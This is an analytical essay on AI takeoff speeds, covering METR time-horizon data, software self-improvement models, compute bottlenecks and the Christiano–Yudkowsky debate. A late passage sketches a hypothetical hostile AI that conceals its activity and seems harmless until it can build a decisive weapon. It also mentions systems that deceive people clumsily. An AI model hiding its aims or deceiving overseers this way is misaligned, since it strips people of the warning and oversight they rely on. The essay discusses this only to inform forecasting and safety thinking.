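METR's own data show that the simple chain of independent steps is wrong. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, though it later re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). If a fatal mistake were equally likely at every moment, GPT-5 should have completed each of these tasks in 40 to 63 percent of its attempts. METR runs an agent six times on each task, so the chance of six successes should have been at most 7 percent, and so should the chance of six failures. In fact, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks and always failed on another third.

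Some tasks evidently contain a step that the model can't do at all, so doing the other steps more carefully won't help. The horizon therefore grows partly because models make fewer slips and partly because they learn to do new things.

### How far to trust the trend

The estimates for the best models are very noisy. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update adds much longer tasks, but METR's figures for how long some of them would take people are only estimates.

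The people METR timed were also new to each task, much like freelance contractors, and someone who knew the project would often have been faster. The tasks are tidier than most paid work, since a computer can score them. Witkin concludes in *Against the METR graph* that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones, including that few of its tasks penalize mistakes. That is a serious limitation because, by the arithmetic above, the same agent would have a much shorter horizon in work where it could not repair a mistake.

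Other kinds of work seem to follow similar trends. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, with less robust data. METR reports similar exponential growth in these areas from different starting levels, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

The sharpest criticism, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses records of AI at work. Naam calculates that the 80 percent horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, is about 16 minutes for real research tasks at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Differences between newcomers and experts might explain a factor of ten, but not the rest. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent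 horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict.

Naam makes a strong case that the benchmark overstates how capable AI is, but OpenAI's figures still show rapid growth. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 percent. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at a 23 percent success rate more than doubled in seven months, unless researchers had started giving them easier work.

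### What each tenfold increase in compute adds

At METR's latest pace, task length grows roughly 27-fold for each tenfold increase in training compute, but much of that growth comes from better software. If effective compute grows by 1.2 to 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, the range of the earlier estimates, each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies task length by about 4 to 7. At that rate, if hardware doubled compute every two years and nothing else improved, task length would double every 2.4 to 3.4 years.

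These figures depend on the assumption that the recent pace reflects lasting returns. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argued that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of all compute and could no longer grow so easily. The 3.6-month doubling time suggests the slowdown had not begun by November. Greenblatt found in 2025 that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps, so the growth had been rapid but continuous.

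Naam reports that, among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to a doubling of the 80 percent horizon. The index's steady rise of about 14 points a year therefore corresponds to 2.8 doublings, or sevenfold growth in task length, every year.

### Success that pays only above a threshold

Suppose a person charges $100 for a 100-step job. An AI agent does it for $10, but nobody checks the result, and every failure costs the customer $900. Using the agent saves money only if it succeeds more than 90 percent of the time.

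| Success on each step | Success on the whole job | Expected cost of using the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | $581 |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | $96 |
| 99.99% | 99% | $19 |

In the first row, no sensible customer uses the agent. In the second, every customer has a reason to switch, although each saves only $4. The number of users can jump at the threshold, but the savings start near zero and grow from there. So adoption can rise suddenly while economic value rises continuously.

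Researchers have had a related argument about "emergent" abilities of language models. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined these as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

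Steady improvement can look sudden on a test that asks for ten-digit answers and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50 percent of the time scores 0.1 percent. At 80 percent per digit it scores 11 percent, and at 95 percent it scores 60 percent. A score that gave credit for each correct digit would show steady improvement.

This explains many apparent jumps, but they still matter. A bank can't use an account number with only nine of its ten digits correct. But a forecaster who gives partial credit, by tracking accuracy per digit, can predict roughly when whole answers will start to come out right. A jump that can be predicted this way is continuous in the sense used here, even though it may be short.

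The dispute is hard to settle, partly because nobody knows which scale is right. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI has equal units, the same objection that critics raise against a common scale of intelligence. A higher score usually means a better model, but a small rise in score may reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. The essay suggests, for instance, that any success rate above zero at making scientific breakthroughs would be transformative. If this is right, a smooth curve on a partial-credit test is no better evidence that ability grew smoothly than a sharp curve is that it jumped.

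Sudden gains on single tasks can also add up to smooth overall progress. Suppose AI goes from useless to useful at each of 100 tasks at some level of compute, and those levels are spread evenly over four orders of magnitude. If compute grows fivefold a year, AI becomes useful at 17 or 18 more tasks every year, and total progress looks smooth. The total can jump only if many tasks depend on the same missing skill.

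### Chimpanzees and humans

People who expect a sudden takeoff think that a modest increase in computing could at some point have a vast effect, and their standard example is human evolution. A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet chimpanzees have no agriculture, science or cities. If brain size corresponded to compute, that gap would equal about eight months of growth in AI training compute at the current rate.

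Christiano objects that evolution was not selecting for that effect. Chimpanzees' survival and reproduction depended little on making tools, doing science or learning from one another. Simple changes might therefore have made them much better at all of these, but natural selection did little to favor those changes. When it happened to start favoring such abilities, they improved very quickly. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems more useful, so they should make the simple improvements as they go along.

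Richard Ngo examined this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and split Christiano's argument into two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, which means absorbing knowledge from others and building on it. Ngo was 50 percent confident in this claim. The second is that AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement, and he was only 30 percent confident in that. Christiano's argument depends on both claims, and if they are independent, the chance that both are true is 15 percent.

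Ngo also considered why other animals lack advanced culture. He put a 45 percent probability on evolution not having selected for it directly, partly because language is useless to a speaker without a listener. This explanation fits Christiano's argument best. Ngo put 40 percent on culture not being very useful until a species has other mental skills, and 15 percent on it being too complex to acquire without them. Both alternatives favour rapid gains in AI, because abilities could arrive quickly once their prerequisites were in place.

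The case for the 40 percent option is that a small gain in copying accuracy can double how long knowledge survives, which leaves more time for somebody to improve it. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, a chain of copying lasts ten links on average, but at 95 percent it lasts twenty.

Ngo argued that the effect of steady growth in compute depends on whether compute and human insight are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, steady growth in compute will smooth out the effect of ideas arriving irregularly. If they are complements, an idea that would have brought a modest gain on earlier computers could bring a large one if it is found later. Ngo guessed that AI had been moving towards complements. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale, which gives his guess some support.

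Ngo called Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing, and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He added that the continuous takeoff Christiano expects would still be much faster than any mainstream view predicts. His assessment seems fair, because the chimpanzee comparison shows that modest differences in brains can have large effects, but it is a single case, and much of the human advantage came from culture built up over many generations.

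*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* makes a similar argument about Einstein, who seems to have been only a little better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections but accomplished far more. One commenter replied, much as Christiano does, that evolution never optimised most people for abstract physics, while developers do optimise AI for abstract reasoning. Another pointed out that anyone slightly ahead of all rivals makes the next discoveries first. Einstein's record is therefore better evidence of the rewards of being first than of how ability grows with intelligence.

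### When copies outnumber people

Even if AI's skill stopped improving, more computing would allow more copies to run. Suppose AI now does a tenth as much work as people do, and the amount doubles every year while human work stays constant. AI would be doing ten times as much work as people in about 6.6 years, because that hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings.

| Year | AI labour (human labour = 1) | Total labour | Growth of the total over the next year |
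|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 29% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 62% |
| 6 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 86% |

AI labour grows at a constant rate, but the growth rate of the total rises from 9 to 86 percent because AI makes up a growing share of it. If AI labour grew as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, this hundredfold increase would take 4.8 years, as in the earlier example. Software that let each copy run on less computing would shorten that time.

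OpenAI's agents already work more hours than its researchers. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents' work there rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once.

But an hour of an agent's work is worth much less than an hour of a researcher's. OpenAI asked staff in its research division what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team. If a team of 60 people with agents is worth as much as a team of 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. By that estimate, 5.7 days of agent work add as much as two thirds of a day of human work. The answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, so the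 ratio is very rough. Agents' work may be worth less partly because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes.

### The tasks that AI does worst

The strongest objection to expecting rapid effects concerns work that requires many different tasks. In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, one bad component can ruin an otherwise excellent product. OpenAI reports that its agents succeed on their own 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success on one didn't affect the others, agents would complete all three only about 7 percent of the time.

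People can do the parts that AI can't, but then their time limits total output. If AI does 90 percent of the work instantly, people can spend all their time on the remaining 10 percent and produce at most ten times as much as before. The next table gives total output, compared with people working alone, when every task is necessary and people can move freely between tasks.

| Share of the work that AI can do | AI is 10 times as fast as people | 100 times as fast | Instant |
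|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the first row, making AI ten times faster again hardly helps, because the half of the work that people still do takes almost all the time. The gains would be even smaller if people could not change jobs so easily. Economists call tasks that limit overall output in this way weak links. In a 2026 model based on American economic history, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti find that weak links make growth speed up only slowly, even after machines have taken over most tasks.

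Weak links are a good reason to expect a slow start, but they can also make the end more abrupt. The limit on output rises from 2 to 2.2 when AI's share of the work goes from 50 to 55 percent, but from 10 to 20 when the share goes from 90 to 95 percent. In the earlier bell-curve example, AI's progress through the tasks slows down, taking almost three years to go from 84 to 98 percent, but the limit on output rises from about 6 to 50 over that time.

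Steady growth in computing can produce a rapid gain only if it eventually lets AI do the last tasks it can't yet do. AI currently lags on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR had models design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

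Evidence from inside AI companies is less discouraging. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic progressing at roughly twice its earlier pace, without faster growth in training compute, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. But AI research consists largely of programming, which AI does best. Many other industries also depend on physical work, personal contact or official approval, which faster chips do little to speed up.

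## What happens if AI speeds up software while hardware keeps to its trend?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow once a machine was more intelligent than any person. Software is the simplest case, because improving it requires no new factories. Suppose AI has taken over a company's research and the company's chips stay the same. If the AI finds a way to run itself on half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, all looking for the next improvement.

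Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find or if something else that research needs runs short. The loop speeds up only if the AI workforce grows faster than the research gets harder.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought, compare the two with a single number, *r*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles once. If *S* is efficiency and *Q* is cumulative research, then

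S = Q^r and dQ/dt = k × S

where *k* is a constant. The second equation makes research effort proportional to efficiency, because efficiency determines how many AI researchers the chips can run.

If *r* is 2, efficiency doubles whenever cumulative research grows by a factor of 1.41 (the square root of 2). Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are working on it, so it takes 0.71 times as long. If *r* is 0.5, cumulative research has to quadruple for efficiency to double. Each doubling then takes four times as much research as the one before, so even with twice as many researchers it takes twice as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

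| Doubling of efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Second | 0.71 months | 1 month | 2 months |
| Third | 0.50 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| Fourth | 0.35 months | 1 month | 8 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 3.3 months | 10 months | 85 years |

If *r* stayed at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 3.4 months. That can't happen, because there must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, and *r* has to fall to zero as software approaches it. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect that limit to be only slightly above the level of the first AI that can automate research.

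The same arithmetic gives the length of a takeoff. By the earlier estimate, 4.2 orders of magnitude of effective compute separate the median professional from the best. AI that matches the best professional would need another 4.2 orders of magnitude, or 14 doublings, to be as far above the best as the best is above the median. If all 14 doublings come from software efficiency and the first takes a month, the full set takes 3.4 months with *r* at 2, 14 months with *r* at 1, and 15 years with *r* at 0.7.

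In reality, hardware would keep improving, so research effort would be proportional to software efficiency multiplied by the amount of hardware. If *r* is below 1, software eventually grows at a steady rate, *r*/(1 − *r*) times that of hardware. With hardware doubling every two years, software ends up doubling every two years if *r* is 0.5 and every six months if *r* is 0.8. If *r* stays above 1, software keeps accelerating, even though hardware follows the same exponential trend as in the other cases.

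### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet measure *r* for AI researchers, but one can estimate it from human research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, the typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28 percent a year over several decades, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year. That gives an *r* of 4, though Eth and Davidson put little trust in it. Their other estimates come from Epoch AI, which measured research effort by the number of researchers in each field.

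| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning problems | 1.1 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of Epoch AI's fields. The 90 percent range for *r* in that field is 0.8 to 2.4, so *r* may be below 1 even there. They then raise the estimate by perhaps a factor of two for improvements such as fine-tuning that add to gains in training, and by perhaps another factor of two for new abilities, which measures of efficiency miss. Their best guess for *r* becomes 1 to 4.

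But computing power was also growing over the same period, and faster machines may account for some of the progress credited to researchers. After adjusting for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lower the range to between 0.5 and 2. They think a software explosion is "at least decently likely" if AI automates research. That is slightly stronger than their figures support, because the range is centered proportionally on 1, and the adjustments behind it are guesses as large as the effect being measured.

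Thorstad objects that defenders of the runaway self-improvement hypothesis have not adequately supported the growth assumptions it depends on. One of his concerns is that ideas become harder to find, which is true in many industries, but *r* already takes this into account. Chip designers have needed more and more research to keep up their rate of progress, yet Davidson estimates *r* at about 7 for computing hardware, or about 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. Both estimates may be somewhat too high. Increasing difficulty stops the loop from accelerating only if it outweighs the growth of the AI workforce. Thorstad's request for better evidence is still reasonable, since nobody has measured *r* with AI doing the research and hardware held constant.

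### Davidson's three-year takeoff

The simple loop starts when AI can do all the research. Davidson's 2023 model also covers the years before that, when people and AI share the work, and it lets hardware and spending respond to AI's progress.

In each round of the model, the effective compute used in training determines what share of tasks AI can do. AI contributes that share of the work in both chip design and software research, which makes computing cheaper and algorithms more efficient. Investors see more impressive systems and pay for larger training runs. All this raises effective compute, so the next AI can do a larger share of tasks. Davidson ran the model many times, drawing values for its 16 main inputs and about 50 minor ones from plausible ranges.

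*The AI explosion might never happen* reports a median of 2.9 years for AI to go from handling 20 percent of cognitive tasks to handling all of them, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th of 12.5. Davidson's best-guess gap would take about eight years to cross without help from AI, so AI's help with its own development accounts for much of the difference between the two times.

Under some assumptions, the explosion doesn't happen. One is that extra researchers mostly get in one another's way, so even 100 million AI researchers add little. Another is that progress depends heavily on the few tasks that AI can't do. Davidson's central value for such bottlenecks comes from economic research on other kinds of work, and it's unclear how well that applies to AI research.

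The 15-fold gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles is the more informative result. Most of the inputs are educated guesses, and one already looks wrong. Davidson expected investors to begin treating AI as a top priority around 2034, but spending on training has already been growing 3.5-fold a year. Budgets that have already grown can't grow as much again during takeoff, so takeoff may last longer than he calculated. On the other hand, a takeoff model built today would start with AI that already does some of the research.

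### The first year after automation

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, gives a median guess that software progress will add about six orders of magnitude of effective compute in the first year after AI fully automates research at an AI company, if the company goes as fast as it can. That is about five years of progress at the recent overall rate. By "fully automates" he means that progress would slow by less than 5 percent if all but five or ten people stopped working on AI research.

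He expects such a company to begin the year with about 20,000 copies of an AI that is roughly as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. Each copy works 50 times as fast as a person, partly because it never rests, so together they do the work of a million researchers. A year later, he expects the company to have 20 million copies working 200 times as fast as people, equivalent to four billion workers. Each copy would also be about 6 standard deviations better than the best human.

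Six orders of magnitude in a year is 20 doublings, or one every 18 days on average. In the simple loop, if the first doubling takes a month, *r* has to be only about 1.1 for all 20 to fit into a year. If *r* is 0.7, the same year brings five or six doublings, or a gain of about 46-fold. Small differences in *r* therefore change the result greatly, and both of these values are well inside Eth and Davidson's range. Greenblatt reached his forecast differently, by estimating how much faster research would go than it had with human researchers, and he regards the result as speculative.

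It is also uncertain how long the first doubling would take. Eth and Davidson think efficiency now doubles about every six months and guess that full automation would cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling took two months and *r* were 1.1, efficiency would double only seven or eight times in the first year.

### An algorithm that arrives late

A steady hardware trend can also end in a fast takeoff without a feedback loop because, as Shulman and Sandberg pointed out, hardware may already be plentiful when researchers find the missing algorithm. If computing capacity grows by a factor *G* each year and the algorithm comes *s* years late, there is enough hardware at discovery to run G^s times as many copies as if it had come on time. After a ten-year delay with price-performance improving at the recent rate, a fixed budget would pay for 54 times as many copies. If total AI capacity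 grew 2.6-fold every year, the factor over those ten years would be about 14,000.

In Sandberg's hardware-limited case, the first human-level system uses so much computing power that little is left for extra copies. Modern AI doesn't fit this case well, because training a model takes vastly more computation than running a copy of it. In one of Davidson's examples, a company trains human-level AI with 10³² operations over four months, and each copy needs 10¹⁶ operations a second to run. A tenth of the chips used for training could then run 100 million copies. Eth and Davidson write that today's largest training clusters could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of the models trained on them.

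So a takeoff can begin with a huge AI workforce even if nobody discovers a crucial algorithm late in AI development. This doesn't hold if the AI reaches human level only by thinking for a very long time. If it needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, 10 million copies do the work of only a few thousand people. Limited hardware would then slow the early takeoff, much as Sandberg described, until developers reduced the computation the AI needs.

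The late discovery also has to be large. Davidson thought a very large jump unlikely, and Christiano expects earlier, weaker systems to use up much of the advantage.

### Experiments need chips

Ideas in AI research have to be tested, and tests use computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10 percent. If the number of chips is fixed, a million AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results.

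Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states the objection with a formula that economists use for production:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*Y* is the speed of software progress, *K* is compute and *L* is research labour, and all three are 1 today. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, both inputs are necessary. As *L* grows without limit, the term L^ρ approaches zero, and *Y* rises toward 2^(−1/ρ) but never exceeds it.

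| ρ | Maximum speed of progress with today's compute |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No limit |

Sceptics at Epoch AI used a value of −0.4, an estimate for labour and machinery in American factories. With that value, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could speed up progress at most sixfold. Progress would then slow again as the research got harder.

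Forethought doubts that estimates from factories are a good guide. The underlying studies mostly compare cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, but automated research could change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers of the same ability, while automated researchers would also become cleverer and faster. In one small survey, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best instead of its median. The median answer was six times.

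The strongest reply to the objection that chips would limit software progress is that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments on AI of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative. But software progress didn't slow down over the past decade, even though the largest training runs grew faster than the world's computing capacity and so fewer such experiments were possible each year.

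Forethought concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. Limited compute would then barely slow the loop at first, but could slow it after several orders of magnitude of progress. This range makes an explosion more likely than the −0.5 Davidson used for bottlenecks in his 2023 model. The estimate rests partly on intuition, because Forethought reached it by considering which maximum speed-ups seem plausible and rejecting any below about tenfold. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could increase effective compute by five orders of magnitude in less than a year.

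Compute could also limit progress even if experiments needed less of it. Gundlach's finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale suggests that some algorithms are useful only with a lot of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues explore an extreme version of this. Normally, effective compute is *A* × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. In their version, it is the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*, so it can't exceed *T*² however good the algorithms become.

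Hardware would then set the pace of takeoff, since software could at most double the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute gained each year. But takeoff could still be fast: if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, effective compute can grow 25-fold a year, and AI can go from matching the median professional to matching the best in three years. If training compute only doubles every two years, the same progress takes 14 years.

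Training time is another obstacle, because a new model may need months of training before it can help design the next one. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter runs. For example, a 30-fold gain could make the next run a third as long and still provide ten times as much effective compute. They think training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

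### Many researchers with the same idea

The simple loop also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful research. Trammell (2026) disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Two factories can make twice as many robots as one, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm contribute no more than one. Some work also has to happen in order. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because each improvement has to be designed, built and tested before the next.

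Better tools for dividing and coordinating research let more researchers work usefully at once. Trammell calls these tools parallelization technology, and the loop's behavior depends on how fast they improve.

| Improvement in parallelization technology | Effect once AI has automated research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the AI workforce grows | The usual explosion |
| Slower than the workforce, but faster than technology in general | An explosion that takes longer |
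| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Faster growth, but no lasting acceleration |

An *r* above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion in Trammell's model. He doesn't estimate which case is most likely. AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can share code and experimental records without years of training. They may also repeat one another's mistakes more often, since copies of the same AI think alike. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that this kind of friction is a reason to expect roughly linear progress, because repetition and waste increase as developers add agents and computing.

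An explosion could also stop early if AI is good at only some parts of the research. If AI can improve only half of the training process, measured by cost, training can become at most twice as efficient, much as weak links limit growth in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts that end this way, because AI is better at some parts of model training than others.

### Is the loop already accelerating?

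Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that this is speeding up its work. Anthropic says AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people and may never do so, but that this could happen sooner than most institutions are ready for.

Faster progress alone does not show that the loop can sustain itself. METR found that Anthropic was moving at roughly twice its earlier pace, but that finding is also compatible with a single speed-up followed by steady growth. Economists led by METR's Tom Cunningham therefore ask whether progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing.

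They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes the return to research, their equivalent of *r*, equal to 1. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, so each point would have to raise it by about 15 percent.

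To estimate the actual gain, they compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at 9 percent a point, so 4.5 points raise productivity by just under half instead of doubling it. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent a point.

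This is evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself over that period, but it is weaker evidence about the present. The 9 percent is an average, and AI's usefulness probably grew fastest near the end. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the average over those points would be 19 percent a point, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on the return to research. It would be about 8 percent a point with a return of 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware, and about 31 percent with a return of 0.5.

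More recent evidence is mixed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently finds AI more useful than before, but research effort may also now be growing faster than the calculation assumes. If software progress hasn't sped up to match, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher.

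In a METR survey in August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8 percent. In a note for METR (2026), two researchers who co-wrote the paper describe its calculation as "very loose" and a first draft. They list several possible bottlenecks but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

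## What does a smooth hardware trend rule out?

Even if software progress accelerates sharply, weaker AI may have changed the world well before the strongest AI arrives. Christiano's main argument for a gradual takeoff is that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology slightly earlier. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would still be extremely valuable, so somebody will already have built it and put it to work.

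Yudkowsky (2021) answered this argument passage by passage and then debated it live with Christiano. Christiano illustrates the argument with a company that can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", because they would then have made enormous profits for six months. A government that wanted a military advantage would have the same reason to start early.

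He reasons about self-improvement in the same way. If a system could improve itself to a superhuman level in a day, then a system from years earlier could have done it in a month, and takeoff would have begun with the earlier system. AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they are.

A steady hardware trend strengthens the argument, because any system a company can afford today was nearly affordable a short while ago. With price-performance growing 49 percent a year, a training run that costs $1 billion now would have cost about $1.2 billion six months ago. Spending $500 million then would have bought 41 percent of the computing that $1 billion buys now. At Greenblatt's rough figure of 1.2 standard deviations (SD) of skill per tenfold increase in compute, the AI from that smaller run would be just under half an SD less skilled. If software efficiency grows two- to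 tenfold a year, using the software of six months ago widens the gap to between 0.6 and 1.1 SD.

So the slightly worse AI could exist, as long as researchers already knew how to build it. Yudkowsky objects that it may have a far smaller effect.

### Small differences with large effects

Yudkowsky says that physics is continuous, but its results do not always "look smooth to a human brain". He points out that the first nuclear reactor was almost ready an hour before it started a self-sustaining reaction. The Wright brothers also built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but those prototypes did not fly 80 percent slower.

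The reactor shows how this can happen. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. If each split causes an average of 0.999 more splits, the reaction dies out, and at 1.001 it grows. After ten generations of neutrons, the two reactions differ by only 2 percent. After 10,000 generations, the first has shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size and the second has grown about 22,000-fold. A generation lasts a fraction of a second, so 10,000 of them pass quickly.

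AI research would behave like this only if each round of improvement were also very quick. In the simple research loop, if the first doubling of efficiency takes a month, ten doublings take about ten months whether *r* is 0.999 or 1.001. Scott Alexander adds in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that an AI has no equivalent of the reactor's neutron loss, so any AI that can keep improving itself is already past the threshold in some sense.

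Yudkowsky's other examples don't need a fast feedback loop. An AI that can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing has a good reason to do nothing suspicious until it can hide everything. Alexander imagines a hostile AI whose IQ is 200, doubles every six months, and must reach 800 before the AI can build a decisive weapon. Its best plan is to seem harmless for a year. Its ability would grow smoothly throughout, but people would see its behaviour change suddenly.

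Laws can have a similar effect. Yudkowsky expects regulators to keep many useful systems off the market, so the economy might show little sign of AI until a system arrives that can ignore the regulators. He was thinking of vaccines, which researchers can now design in about a day but which may take years to get approved. Christiano doubted that every country would block factories, robots and solar panels for long.

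### A true step and a steep slope

A steep, continuous rise in AI capability can look like a sudden jump from a distance, but it passes through every level in between. At some point there will be systems that are moderately general, or that try to deceive people and do it badly. Researchers can study those systems and get more than one attempt at making AI safe, whereas with a true jump the first attempt has to work.

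These in-between systems help only if they last long enough to study. In the earlier example of 14 doublings in 3.4 months, with *r* at 2, the first doubling takes a month and the last takes about eight hours. Systems exist at every intermediate level of efficiency, but the last few levels go by within days.

Infrequent releases can also make smooth progress look abrupt. If a company improves a model every week but releases a new version once a year, its customers see one large jump each year. Christiano expects that usefulness will rise smoothly and that arbitrary decisions about when to release will determine the size of the visible jumps.

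### Choosing the curve in advance

Almost any history looks smooth on some chart if you can choose the chart afterwards. Suppose, as Alexander does, that a measure of how badly AI predicts text falls by one point a year, and that AI is useless at 80 points but can take over the world at 79. Progress on the chart is gradual, but it gives no warning because nobody knows that 79 is the dangerous score.

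Christiano answered that people should name the measures they care about in advance. He was willing to forecast gradual change in the number of jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or its scores on any existing benchmark. If Yudkowsky thought these were the wrong measures, he could propose others. Otherwise, Christiano saw no basis for treating each new surprise as a success for Yudkowsky's view.

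This demand is fair, but it is hard to turn into a test. Yudkowsky also expects most trends to continue until shortly before the end, so the two men make similar predictions for ordinary years. Years of smooth progress are therefore weaker evidence against him than they seem.

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave about an 8 percent chance that AI would win a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. This counts somewhat in Yudkowsky's favour, but it is a single case. Progress was faster than Christiano expected, but the result doesn't show that it came in a jump.

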